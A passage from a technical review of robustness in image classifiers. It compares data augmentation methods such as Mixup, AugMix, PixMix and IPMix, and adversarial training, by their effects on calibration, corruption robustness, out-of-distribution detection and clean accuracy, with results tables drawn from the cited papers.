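On ImageNet, however, the harm to calibration was tiny. Wen and colleagues report that adding Mixup to the ensemble with shared weights raised the ECE from 2.0% to 2.1% and accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5%. The harm is therefore a risk to check for, and its size depends on how confident the ensemble members were to begin with.

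This underconfidence should also be easier to repair than the damage from label smoothing in selective classification, because the level of confidence is wrong but the ranking of predictions may still be good. Wen and colleagues cite concurrent work that corrected the underconfidence by adjusting the ensemble's confidence. Their own method, CAMixup, compares accuracy with confidence for every class on a validation set after each training epoch, then applies Mixup in the next epoch only to classes where the model is overconfident. On CIFAR-10, cats and dogs received Mixup in more than 80% of epochs, and cars and ships in fewer than 10%. Compared with ordinary Mixup, CAMixup cut the ECE of the shared-weight ensemble by more than a factor of five on the CIFAR tests and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. On ImageNet it reached 77.4% accuracy with an ECE of 1.5%. *Diverse Ensembles Improve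 Calibration* (2020) instead gives each ensemble member a different augmentation and mixes in some unaltered images, and reports better calibration and accuracy on both familiar and shifted data.

How cautious a model should be also depends on the test images. Wen and colleagues observe that models tend to become overconfident as corruption worsens. An ensemble that is too cautious on clean photographs may therefore be better calibrated on badly corrupted ones, and tuning its confidence on clean images alone could make it overconfident on corrupted images.

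## Data augmentation: which kinds improve one axis and which improve all

Data augmentation randomly alters the training images, so the network sees a different version of each one every time. Ordinary training already crops and flips images. Stronger augmentation can change how a network handles corrupted images and how confident it is. Some methods change the labels as well as the images.

### How the main methods alter an image

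Cutout blanks out a randomly placed square and keeps the label. If the square covers a cat's face, the network has to recognise the cat by its ears, paws or tail.

Mixup blends two images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion. For images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, and a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

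With $\lambda = 0.7$, a cat image blended with a dog image gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog", and the loss is lowest when the network outputs those probabilities.

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. A 16 × 16 patch from a dog photograph covers a quarter of a 32 × 32 cat photograph, so the label becomes 75% cat and 25% dog.

AutoAugment chains ordinary operations, such as rotating the image or changing its colours. A search procedure picks the combinations that give the highest accuracy on a validation set.

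AugMix skips the search and picks operations at random. It sends several copies of an image through separate short chains of operations $C_i$, averages the results with random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and blends the average with the original:

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_i w_i\, C_i(x)$$

The blend contains only versions of one photograph, so the label stays the same.

PixMix also mixes in pictures that belong to no class. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate a particular unit of a neural network. They chose such pictures because they have complex structure, which random noise lacks. For each training image, PixMix

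1. applies one random standard operation, with a probability of one half;
2. picks a number of mixing rounds between 0 and 4;
3. in each round, takes either a freshly altered copy of the photograph or a picture from the collection, and mixes it in by addition or multiplication;
4. keeps the original label.

For a current image $x$ and a picture $u$, addition gives $ax + bu$ and multiplication gives $x^a u^b$. PixMix draws $a$ and $b$ separately, so they need not add up to 1.

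### Ignoring a change or being less sure

Cutout, AutoAugment, AugMix and PixMix preserve the label. When a fractal covers half of the cat in an image, the target is still 100% "cat", so the network learns to ignore the fractal.

Mixup and CutMix mix the training labels, and Chun and colleagues attribute the low confidence of networks trained with either method to this mixing.

Label mixing should therefore mostly affect how confident the model is, while label-preserving augmentation should mostly affect its accuracy on altered inputs. The PixMix experiments allow a rough check of this.

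### The measurements on CIFAR-100

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, an image network with more channels per layer than usual, for 100 epochs on each CIFAR dataset. On ImageNet they fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs. Besides the axes already defined, they measured prediction consistency by showing the network short sequences in which an image gradually rotates, brightens or otherwise changes, and counting how often the predicted class flips between consecutive frames.

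The CIFAR-100 results, in percent, are below. The calibration errors are root-mean-square values on corrupted images, and only for AUROC is higher better.

| Training | Corruption error | Flip rate | Error under attack | Calibration error | OOD detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0 | 10.7 | 96.8 | 31.2 | 77.7 |
| Cutout | 51.5 | 11.9 | 98.5 | 31.1 | 74.3 |
| Mixup | 48.0 | 9.5 | 97.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
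| CutMix | 51.5 | 12.0 | 97.0 | 29.3 | 74.4 |
| AutoAugment | 47.0 | 11.2 | 98.1 | 24.9 | 80.4 |
| AugMix | 35.4 | 6.5 | 95.6 | 18.8 | 84.9 |
| PixMix | 30.5 | 5.7 | 92.9 | 8.1 | 89.3 |

Mixup cuts the calibration error by more than half but lowers the AUROC by 6 points. PixMix improves both, along with every other measure in the table, but the network still misclassifies 92.9% of attacked images.

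Mixup and PixMix seem to improve calibration in different ways. Mixup lowers the error on corrupted images by only 2 points but the calibration error by 18, so nearly all of the calibration gain must come from lower confidence. PixMix lowers the error by 19.5 points. Even if its confidence had not changed, the extra accuracy would have narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by about that much, which is most of the 23-point fall in calibration error.

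If this reading is right, Mixup should worsen calibration wherever the network has little overconfidence to correct. It does so on clean CIFAR-10 images, where ordinary training reaches 95.6% accuracy with a calibration error of 6.4% and Mixup raises that error to 12.5%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Mixup lowers the error from 22.7% to 12.1%. PixMix lowers it on both sets, to 2.6% on clean images and 3.7% on corrupted ones.

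Hendrycks and colleagues also separated the effect of the added pictures from that of the mixing procedure by having PixMix mix each photograph only with altered copies of itself. This version had a corruption error of 34.1%, a calibration error of 15.5% and an AUROC of 86.5%. They describe this as severe harm, which is fair in comparison with full PixMix, but the results are still far better than those of ordinary training and keep about three quarters of the gain in AUROC. The added pictures matter most for calibration and for resistance to attack, where the version without them gains almost nothing (its error under attack is 96.7%).

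The type of picture matters too. Replacing the fractals and feature visualizations with 300,000 ordinary photographs gave an AUROC of 86.2%, slightly below the result with no pictures.

### Does every other augmentation lose somewhere?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that PixMix is the first augmentation method to achieve a Pareto improvement over ordinary training on a broad range of measures, because all the others fall below the baseline on some metric. Their own printed results contradict this for ImageNet. The comparison there has twelve measures: clean error, three kinds of altered images, two consistency scores, four calibration errors and two detection scores. AutoAugment and AugMix beat the baseline on all twelve. Some of the figures are:

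| Training | Clean error | Corruption error (mCE) | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 78.2 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 79.7 |
| Mixup | 22.7 | 72.7 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 72.2 |
| AutoAugment | 22.4 | 73.8 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 84.4 |
| AugMix | 22.8 | 71.0 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 84.2 |
| PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 85.7 |

In the supplementary results, Noise2Net, which passes training images through a second network with randomly disturbed weights, also beats the baseline on all twelve. Cutout does worse than the baseline only on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the ImageNet classes, where its error is 64.8% against the baseline's 63.8%. SIN, which trains on a mixture of clean photographs and photographs redrawn in other artistic styles, lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points but improves everything else.

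These ImageNet comparisons exclude adversarial attacks because every model's accuracy fell to zero at the chosen perturbation budget. The CIFAR-100 comparisons include them, and AugMix again beats the baseline on every measure. AutoAugment doesn't, because its predictions flip more often than the baseline's and it is less robust to attacks.

On CIFAR-10, AugMix improves accuracy, consistency, calibration and resistance to attack compared with ordinary training, but it lowers the AUROC for out-of-distribution detection from 91.9% to 89.2%. AutoAugment raises the AUROC to 93.2% but increases the error under attack from 91.3% to 95.1%.

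The claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. Of the six augmentations tested on all three datasets, only PixMix beats the baseline on every measure on every dataset. AugMix falls short on one axis on one dataset. The comparison was also not entirely fair to AugMix, because Hendrycks and colleagues left out its consistency loss, which rewards similar predictions for different versions of an image. They left it out because it needs at least three times as much memory. The other methods compared with PixMix have no such loss, so the omission affected only AugMix.

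### Where the gains in OOD detection come from

Three of the seven sets of unfamiliar images in the PixMix tests are synthetic. For a ResNet-18 trained on scenes from Places365, Hendrycks and colleagues give the AUROC for each set:

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | PixMix |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2 | 100.0 |
| Two-valued random noise | 47.7 | 100.0 |
| Synthetic blobs | 41.9 | 100.0 |
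| Textures | 66.6 | 80.3 |
| House numbers | 96.6 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet objects | 63.0 | 71.5 |
| Scenes from other classes | 61.5 | 62.3 |
| Average | 64.2 | 87.6 |

The average rises by 23 points, but the three synthetic sets account for 84% of that. Without them it rises from 71.9% to 78.4%. On scenes of unknown types, the hardest case and the one most like a real failure, PixMix gains less than a point. (Outlier exposure, which trains on images from outside the classes, gains only 1.6 points there.)

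An independent benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), supports this. It compared about 40 detection methods and tested several augmentations on ImageNet and a 200-class subset. It used no synthetic noise as unfamiliar images and divided the image sets into "near" ones, which are hard to tell from ImageNet, and "far" ones, such as textures and plants. Each entry below gives the AUROC for near images, then far images. ASH is a score that removes most of a network's late activations before computing the logits.

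| Training | 200 classes, MSP | 1,000 classes, MSP | 1,000 classes, ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| AugMix | 83.49 / 90.68 | 77.49 / 86.67 | 82.16 / 96.05 |
| PixMix | 82.15 / 90.23 | 76.86 / 85.63 | 78.92 / 92.17 |
| RegMixup | 84.13 / 90.81 | 77.04 / 86.31 | 78.45 / 95.35 |

With MSP, PixMix improves detection by less than a point on the full ImageNet, whereas its own paper reports 6 points. On the 200-class version, detection of near images falls by 1.2 points and accuracy by 0.6 points. With ASH, detection of far images falls by 3.6 points. So PixMix is not a Pareto improvement on this benchmark, and its large detection gains seem to depend heavily on noise and other synthetic images in the test data.

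Of the six augmentations Zhang and colleagues tested this way, AugMix is the only one that improves both accuracy and the detection of near and far out-of-distribution images with every score they tried. Its gains range from almost nothing to 4 points. The ImageNet results come from single training runs, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps detection in many cases. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which describes an earlier edition of the benchmark, had already reported that simple preprocessing methods could achieve the best scores. However, training on style-altered images lowered near-OOD AUROC on the benchmark's 200-class version from 83.3% to 81.0%.

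The results for label mixing conflict more. RegMixup, a variant that adds the Mixup loss to the ordinary loss on unmixed images, improves detection with MSP on both datasets. Plain Mixup lowered the ImageNet AUROC from 79.7% to 72.2% in the PixMix experiments. One possible reason is that a network trained with Mixup rarely sees a clean image with a full label, so it never learns to be much more confident on clean images than on others. But the two experiments also used different test images, and neither compared the two versions directly.

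CutMix lowered the detection AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 3 points in the PixMix experiments, but Chun and colleagues found that it cut the detection error from 18.1% to 11.0%. In their experiments, CutMix also raised the corruption error from 45.1% to 49.8%, while Mixup had the opposite effects, lowering the corruption error to 42.8% and raising the detection error to 39.1%. The corruption results are reliable, since both papers also find on ImageNet that Mixup improves corruption robustness considerably and CutMix barely changes it. The detection results are doubtful because Chun and colleagues tested on resized images from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN (a set of scenes). Zhang and colleagues exclude such resized sets because they contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial.

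Zhang and colleagues also ran a full-spectrum test, in which corrupted and restyled photographs of known classes count as familiar. Most detectors lost more than 10 points of near AUROC on ImageNet because they flagged altered photographs as unknown. Augmentation recovers some of this loss. With MSP, AugMix raised the near AUROC from 60.8% to 63.1% and PixMix raised it to 62.5%, while accuracy on the combined clean and altered photographs rose from 54.4% to about 57% for both. With a score called SHE, which compares an image's internal features with stored patterns for each class, AugMix raised the near AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7%. Robustness and detection improve together here because a network that recognises a blurry dog assigns it higher confidence, which makes the detector less likely to flag it as unknown.

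### Augmented images that resemble unknown classes

There is also an argument that augmentation should harm detection. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2022) point out in *OOD Augmentation May Be at Odds with Open-Set Recognition* that an altered image can fall outside the training distribution, close to classes the model should reject. For example, if a digit classifier knows "6" but not "9", training it on a strongly rotated 6 labelled "6" teaches it to be confident about a shape that looks like a 9.

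They propose two measures of how far an augmentation moves images from the original data. Both use a network trained without augmentation. The simpler measure is the AUROC for telling original images from altered ones by the network's MSP, so a higher score means a bigger change. On CIFAR-10, Cutout scores 0.60, AutoAugment 0.73, Mixup 0.76 and rotation 0.90. The other measure divides the network's loss on altered images by its loss on the originals.

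A low score is not enough, because an augmentation that barely changes the images also does little against overfitting. To test the balance, Azizmalayeri and Rohban fine-tuned a small vision transformer on six of the ten classes in each of three datasets and used the other four as unknown classes, with five different splits. The AUROC was:

| Augmentation | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
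|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 98.5% | 94.2% | 76.8% |
| RandAugment | 97.4% | 94.7% | 80.5% |
| Flips and rotations | 95.7% | 89.9% | 74.6% |
| Flips, rotations and AutoAugment | 94.6% | 86.6% | 79.5% |

On both digit datasets, where overfitting is a minor problem, adding AutoAugment to flips and rotations made detection worse. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC by almost 5 points. So an augmentation can help or harm detection, depending on whether the benefit of more varied training images outweighs the harm from strange ones.

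The digit results support the argument well, since flipping or rotating a digit can change what it is. The evidence is weaker for photographs. On CIFAR-10, flips are closer to the original data than AutoAugment is by both measures, yet Azizmalayeri and Rohban class flips as high-risk based on all three datasets together. The PixMix results also conflict with a simple version of the argument. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training a network to label a cat covered in fractals as "cat" made it less likely to treat fractal-like patterns as familiar, although they note that one might expect the opposite. Presumably it matters that the cat is still visible, so the network can learn to rely on the cat and ignore the pattern.

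Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why augmentation often helps, though they did not test it. In their account, networks learn features that correlate with a label but don't define the object, such as fine textures, and then assign high confidence to unfamiliar images that happen to contain them. Augmentation that disturbs these features but leaves the object intact makes them less useful in training.

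### Why training on noise can hurt on fog

So far corruption robustness has counted as one axis, but its average can hide a trade-off between corruptions. The simplest augmentation, adding random Gaussian noise to every training image, shows this. Chun and colleagues measured the following error rates on CIFAR-100, with the corruptions in their four standard groups:

| Training | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
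|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.5% | 74.6% | 46.8% | 30.7% | 38.7% |
| With Gaussian noise | 19.5% | 54.6% | 48.4% | 31.5% | 38.5% |

The average corruption error fell from 45.1% to 42.0%, with essentially all of the improvement coming from the noise group. That improvement is less informative because noise is also one of the test corruptions. The other axes got worse, with the ECE rising from 8.0% to 9.8% and the OOD detection error from 18.1% to 25.2%.

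In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues explain such patterns by spatial frequency. The Fourier transform describes any image as a sum of waves of brightness. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and carry its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry edges and fine texture. The change that a corruption makes to an image can be described in the same way. Noise alters neighbouring pixels independently, so it is relatively strong in the high frequencies, while fog and changes of contrast are concentrated in the low ones.

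For contrast, a line of algebra makes this plain. Lowering the contrast by a factor $c$ pulls each pixel towards the mean brightness $\mu$:

$$x' = \mu + c\,(x-\mu) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x' - x = -(1-c)(x-\mu)$$

The difference is a faint negative of the photograph. Most of the variation in a natural photograph is at low frequencies, so most of the difference is too.

A network trained on noisy images learns to depend less on fine detail, which noise makes unreliable. That protects it from noise but leaves it more dependent on the broad patterns that fog and low contrast disturb. Yin and colleagues checked this by measuring how sensitive networks are to disturbances at each frequency. Ordinary networks were highly sensitive at all but the lowest frequencies. On both CIFAR-10 and a larger dataset, noise training greatly reduced sensitivity at high frequencies and slightly increased it at the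 lowest. On the corruption benchmark, noise training helped with all kinds of noise and many kinds of blur but hurt on fog and contrast. Figures from Chun and colleagues show that it does not always help with blur.

According to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), augmentations that disturb high frequencies reduce clean accuracy because they make the network discard features that are useful on clean images.

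According to the same 2021 paper, Yin and colleagues found that training on random low-frequency disturbances did not make networks robust to low-frequency corruptions and even worsened performance on fog. One reason given is that such disturbances destroy the natural statistics of images. So a corruption's frequency helps predict whether noise training will hurt performance on it, but is not enough to design an augmentation against it.

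Limiting the noise to a random patch of each image reduces the loss of clean accuracy, but the robustness gains are still biased towards noise corruptions. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) reports that this method matched the overall corruption score of training on style-altered images (0.693 for both, where lower is better). When noise corruptions were excluded, the patch method scored worse (0.718 against 0.699).

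Varied augmentations avoid most of the conflict. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) argues that methods such as AugMix raise robustness overall because their operations cover low, middle and high frequencies. The ImageNet results of Hendrycks and colleagues agree. These are errors relative to AlexNet:

| Training | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Fog | Contrast |
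|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78 | 81 | 69 | 75 |
| AugMix | 69 | 74 | 58 | 59 |
| PixMix | 53 | 77 | 58 | 53 |

AugMix and PixMix both improve robustness to noise, fog and contrast changes together, so the trade-off between noise and fog robustness comes from training on noise and is not a general limit on corruption robustness. PixMix's lead over AugMix comes mostly from noise, and AugMix is better on motion blur.

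### Combining augmentations

If different augmentations help different axes, stacking them might seem the natural way to improve all. Huang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *IPMix*, tried it on CIFAR-100 with one method of each type:

| Training | Clean error | Corruption error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.3% | 50.0% | 14.6% |
| Mixup | 20.5% | 45.9% | 10.5% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 20.2% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
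| Mixup, CutMix and AugMix | 23.4% | 50.1% | 25.6% |

Mixup improves all three measures, but adding CutMix more than doubles the calibration error. This resembles the double correction from combining Mixup with label smoothing, since CutMix also softens the labels. Huang and colleagues suggest that the combined changes make images too hard to learn from. They also blame manifold intrusion, in which a blend of two images looks like a real example of some class but carries a different label.

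Not every combination does harm. When Hendrycks and colleagues added CutMix to PixMix on CIFAR-100, calibration error on clean images fell from 7.0% to 4.4%, AUROC barely changed (89.3% to 89.5%), and corruption error rose slightly, from 30.5% to 30.9%. Only one of the two methods mixes labels, which may be why calibration did not get worse.

IPMix combines the types of augmentation without mixing any labels. It mixes a photograph $x_1$ with a fractal $x_2$ through a mask $B$, multiplying pixel by pixel:

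$$\tilde{x} = B \odot x_1 + (1-B)\odot x_2$$

If every entry of $B$ equals $\lambda$, the fractal covers the whole image faintly, as in Mixup. If the entries equal $\lambda$ inside a patch and 1 elsewhere, the fractal appears only in the patch, as in CutMix. The label stays the same because a fractal belongs to no class. Like AugMix, IPMix runs several chains of operations in parallel, averages their outputs with random weights and blends in the original photograph. Its chains include these mixing steps as well as ordinary operations.

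IPMix reached a clean error of 19.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 20.4% for PixMix and 21.3% for ordinary training, using the same type of Wide ResNet as in the PixMix experiments. These are averages over three runs that varied by less than 0.2 points. Huang and colleagues also report that IPMix improves corruption robustness, resistance to attack, consistency, calibration and OOD detection, and that it matches or beats the best earlier methods on several benchmarks.

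The arrangement of the steps mattered as much as the steps themselves. Huang and colleagues also tested a different network, a ResNeXt-29, with the operations applied one after another to a single image instead of in parallel chains. This lowered its corruption error slightly, from 28.1% to 27.4%, but raised its calibration error from 3.8% to 13.5%. They chose the parallel version, even though the sequential one did better on both clean accuracy and corruption robustness.

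## Adversarial training and its cost on the other axes

The augmentations covered so far do little against an attacker. Adversarial training, the main defence, also alters the training images, but it searches for the alteration that most increases the network's current loss.

### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the training images. Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause within a budget $\varepsilon$. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the objective as

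$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta) \Big]$$

No formula gives the inner maximum for a deep network, so developers approximate it with an attack, usually PGD. With an $L_\infty$ budget, one training step

1. takes a batch of images, often with a little random noise added;
2. runs the attack on the batch, typically for about ten moves that each shift every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$;
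3. updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with their original labels.

With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, a pixel that starts at 100 can reach 108 in four moves but can't go higher. The search must restart at every training step because the weights have changed and the old distortions may no longer be the worst. Ten moves require ten extra gradient computations, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

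### Why clean accuracy can fall

In ordinary training, the network has to classify one version of each cat photograph correctly. In adversarial training, it has to classify as "cat" every version in which no pixel value has changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The boundary between cats and dogs therefore can't pass through any of these sets of altered images. The network also can't rely on any pattern that an attacker can erase within this limit. A faint fur texture spread over thousands of pixels may be good evidence for "cat", but an attacker can remove it if it changes each pixel value by less than 8.

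The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depends on the amount of data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on few images, it raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), because it worked like strong data augmentation. As they added images, the gain shrank and eventually became a loss. On the full datasets, clean accuracy fell as the attacker was allowed larger perturbations.

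### A distribution in which the two goals conflict

Tsipras and colleagues also prove that for some data the loss remains even with unlimited training examples. In their toy problem the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the inputs are

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

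One strong feature matches the label with probability $p$ (say 95%), and $d$ weak features are each drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is shifted very slightly towards the label.

With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature is right only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift that mean to $-0.03y$, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attacker can only reduce the magnitude of $x_1$ from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses $x_1$ alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

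A cleverer classifier cannot combine the two results, because some attacked examples look exactly like natural examples of the other class. Suppose the label is $+1$ and $x_1$ is $+1$. After the attack, the weak features look like those of a $-1$. Natural examples of class $-1$ whose strong feature came out wrong look the same, and they make up 5% of that class. If a classifier gets a fraction $a$ of such attacked examples right, it must get the same fraction $a$ of the natural look-alikes wrong, which costs at least $0.05a$ in clean accuracy. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore requires $a \le 0.2$, and limits accuracy under attack to 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. In general, for a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$,

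$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%.

This impossibility claim is sound, but only for data of this kind. The evidence from trained networks available at the time was weaker. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that smaller distortions were enough to fool the more accurate ones. That is a correlation across models, and Hesse and colleagues found a positive correlation between accuracy and adversarial robustness in their newer, larger pool.

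### Are real image classes far enough apart?

The two classes in the toy problem overlap, but Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in image datasets do not. They call data $r$-separated if any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and prove that for such data some classifier is perfectly accurate even against attacks of size $r$.

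The proof uses a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class, where the distance to a class is the distance to the closest possible image of that class. A cat photograph is at distance 0 from the cats and at least $2r$ from the dogs. An attack that moves it by less than $r$ leaves it closer than $r$ to the cats and farther than $r$ from the dogs, so the classifier still labels it "cat".

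To see whether real data meet the condition, they measured $L_\infty$ distances in four datasets, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
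| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The proof requires images from different classes to be at least twice the perturbation budget apart. All four datasets meet this condition, except for a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification.

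That conclusion goes further than the measurement allows, because a finite sample of points with thousands of dimensions is almost always well separated. If 50,000 points were drawn from the toy problem with the numbers above, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attacker's budget is only 0.06. The sample would pass the separation test, even though by the theorem no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, and that close pairs may exist but be too rare to appear in the test sets.

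They show that some classifier can get these particular benchmark images right under attack, but not whether any classifier could do so for new photographs. Human vision may be better evidence that one could, since people hardly notice such distortions. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks also use brittle patterns that people ignore.

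### Existing in principle and learning in practice

Yang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. Ordinary training reached 93.8% accuracy on clean test images and 0% under attack, while adversarial training reached 83.5% and 43.5%. The adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its own training images correctly without an attack and about 93% with one. It had enough capacity to be both accurate and robust on images it had seen, but current methods did not make that performance generalize fully to new images.

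One reason may be a shortage of data. For linear classifiers on separated data, *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that the number of examples needed for robustness can grow in proportion to the number of values in each input, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy does not. A robust classifier can therefore exist but take more examples to learn than are available.

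Better regularization also helps. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images. When Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, clean accuracy on images of house numbers rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.7%. On CIFAR-10, none of the robust methods exceeded 87% on clean images, with or without dropout.

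*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is the largest collection of such results. This public leaderboard tests every submitted defence with the same ensemble of four attacks, because many published defences had proved much less robust than claimed. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the leading entry in 2021 used extra training data and had an accuracy of 92.2% on clean images and 66.6% under attack. The best entry without extra data had 88.5% and 64.6%. Croce and colleagues found that extra data eased the trade-off, but every highly robust model still had noticeably lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks, which reach about 95%.

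The methods tested therefore reduce clean accuracy, but the loss is smaller with more data and better regularization. Neither proof establishes how small it can become for photographs.

### Eleven matched pairs on ImageNet

Adversarial training can worsen more than clean accuracy. Hesse and colleagues compared 11 ImageNet models with adversarially trained versions of the same designs. The averages are below, and accuracy on altered images is given as a share of clean accuracy. "Restyled" images include sketches, silhouettes and paintings. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its texture suggests another class, as in an image of a cat with elephant skin.

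| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82% | 74% | p < 0.05 |
| Attacked images, relative to clean | 12% | 52% | p < 0.05 |
| Corrupted images, relative to clean | 66% | 62% | none |
| Restyled images, relative to clean | 60% | 63% | none |
| Calibration error | 0.0056 | 0.0068 | p < 0.2 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.72 | p < 0.05 |

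The calibration measure combines ECE with a related score, so its values can't be compared with ECE figures from other papers. A p-value just under 0.2 is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in almost one in five comparisons.

The relative scores understate how much accuracy falls on corrupted and restyled images after adversarial training. Multiplying them by clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of actual accuracy. On corrupted images, accuracy falls from about 54% to 46%, mostly because the model is less accurate overall. On restyled images, it falls from about 49% to 47%, even though the relative score rises. That rise does not meet even the loosest significance threshold used by Hesse and colleagues, although they list better accuracy on restyled images among the benefits of adversarial training.

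Results on CIFAR-10 are more favourable. Croce and colleagues found that robust models tended to be considerably more accurate than an ordinary model on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, particularly when the training attack used an $L_2$ budget. The two studies used different datasets, budgets and types of attack, so each result could be right for its own setting, and developers can't assume that adversarial training will improve accuracy on corrupted images.

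Training with mild random noise harms clean accuracy much less than training against worst-case perturbations. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with uniform noise of various strengths. Noise of at most 0.01 per pixel value gave the best clean accuracy, slightly better than no noise. Chun and colleagues tested stronger Gaussian noise, which lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3 points, so the conflict between random alterations and clean accuracy depends on how strong the alterations are.

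### Reliance on misleading cues

Accuracy on new kinds of images can also fall because a network relies on a cue that stops working. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, grass helps to predict "cow", but it doesn't help when the test images show cows on a beach. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied this in linear regression with separate core features (the cow) and spurious ones (the grass). Adversarial training with $L_1$ or $L_2$ budgets increased reliance on the spurious features. With an $L_\infty$ budget, it did so only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones.

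A simple linear model makes the pattern plausible. Suppose that in training the cow feature and the grass feature both equal the label, and the model predicts $w_1 x_{\text{cow}} + w_2 x_{\text{grass}}$. An attacker with an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can shift the prediction by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$. This is $\varepsilon$ if the model uses only the cow feature, with weights (1, 0), but about $0.71\varepsilon$ if it uses both equally, with weights (0.5, 0.5), so robust training puts weight on the grass feature too. With an $L_\infty$ budget, the largest shift is $\varepsilon(|w_1| + |w_2|)$, which is $\varepsilon$ in both cases, so splitting the weight doesn't help. But if the grass feature is twice as large as the cow feature, weights of (0, 0.5) predict equally well and halve the shift.

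The effect is hard to see in the ImageNet pairs of Hesse and colleagues. The score for relying on the object instead of the background fell only from 0.94 to 0.93, which is not a significant change. The mechanism is clear in linear models, but its importance for image networks remains uncertain.

### Less overconfident but often worse calibrated

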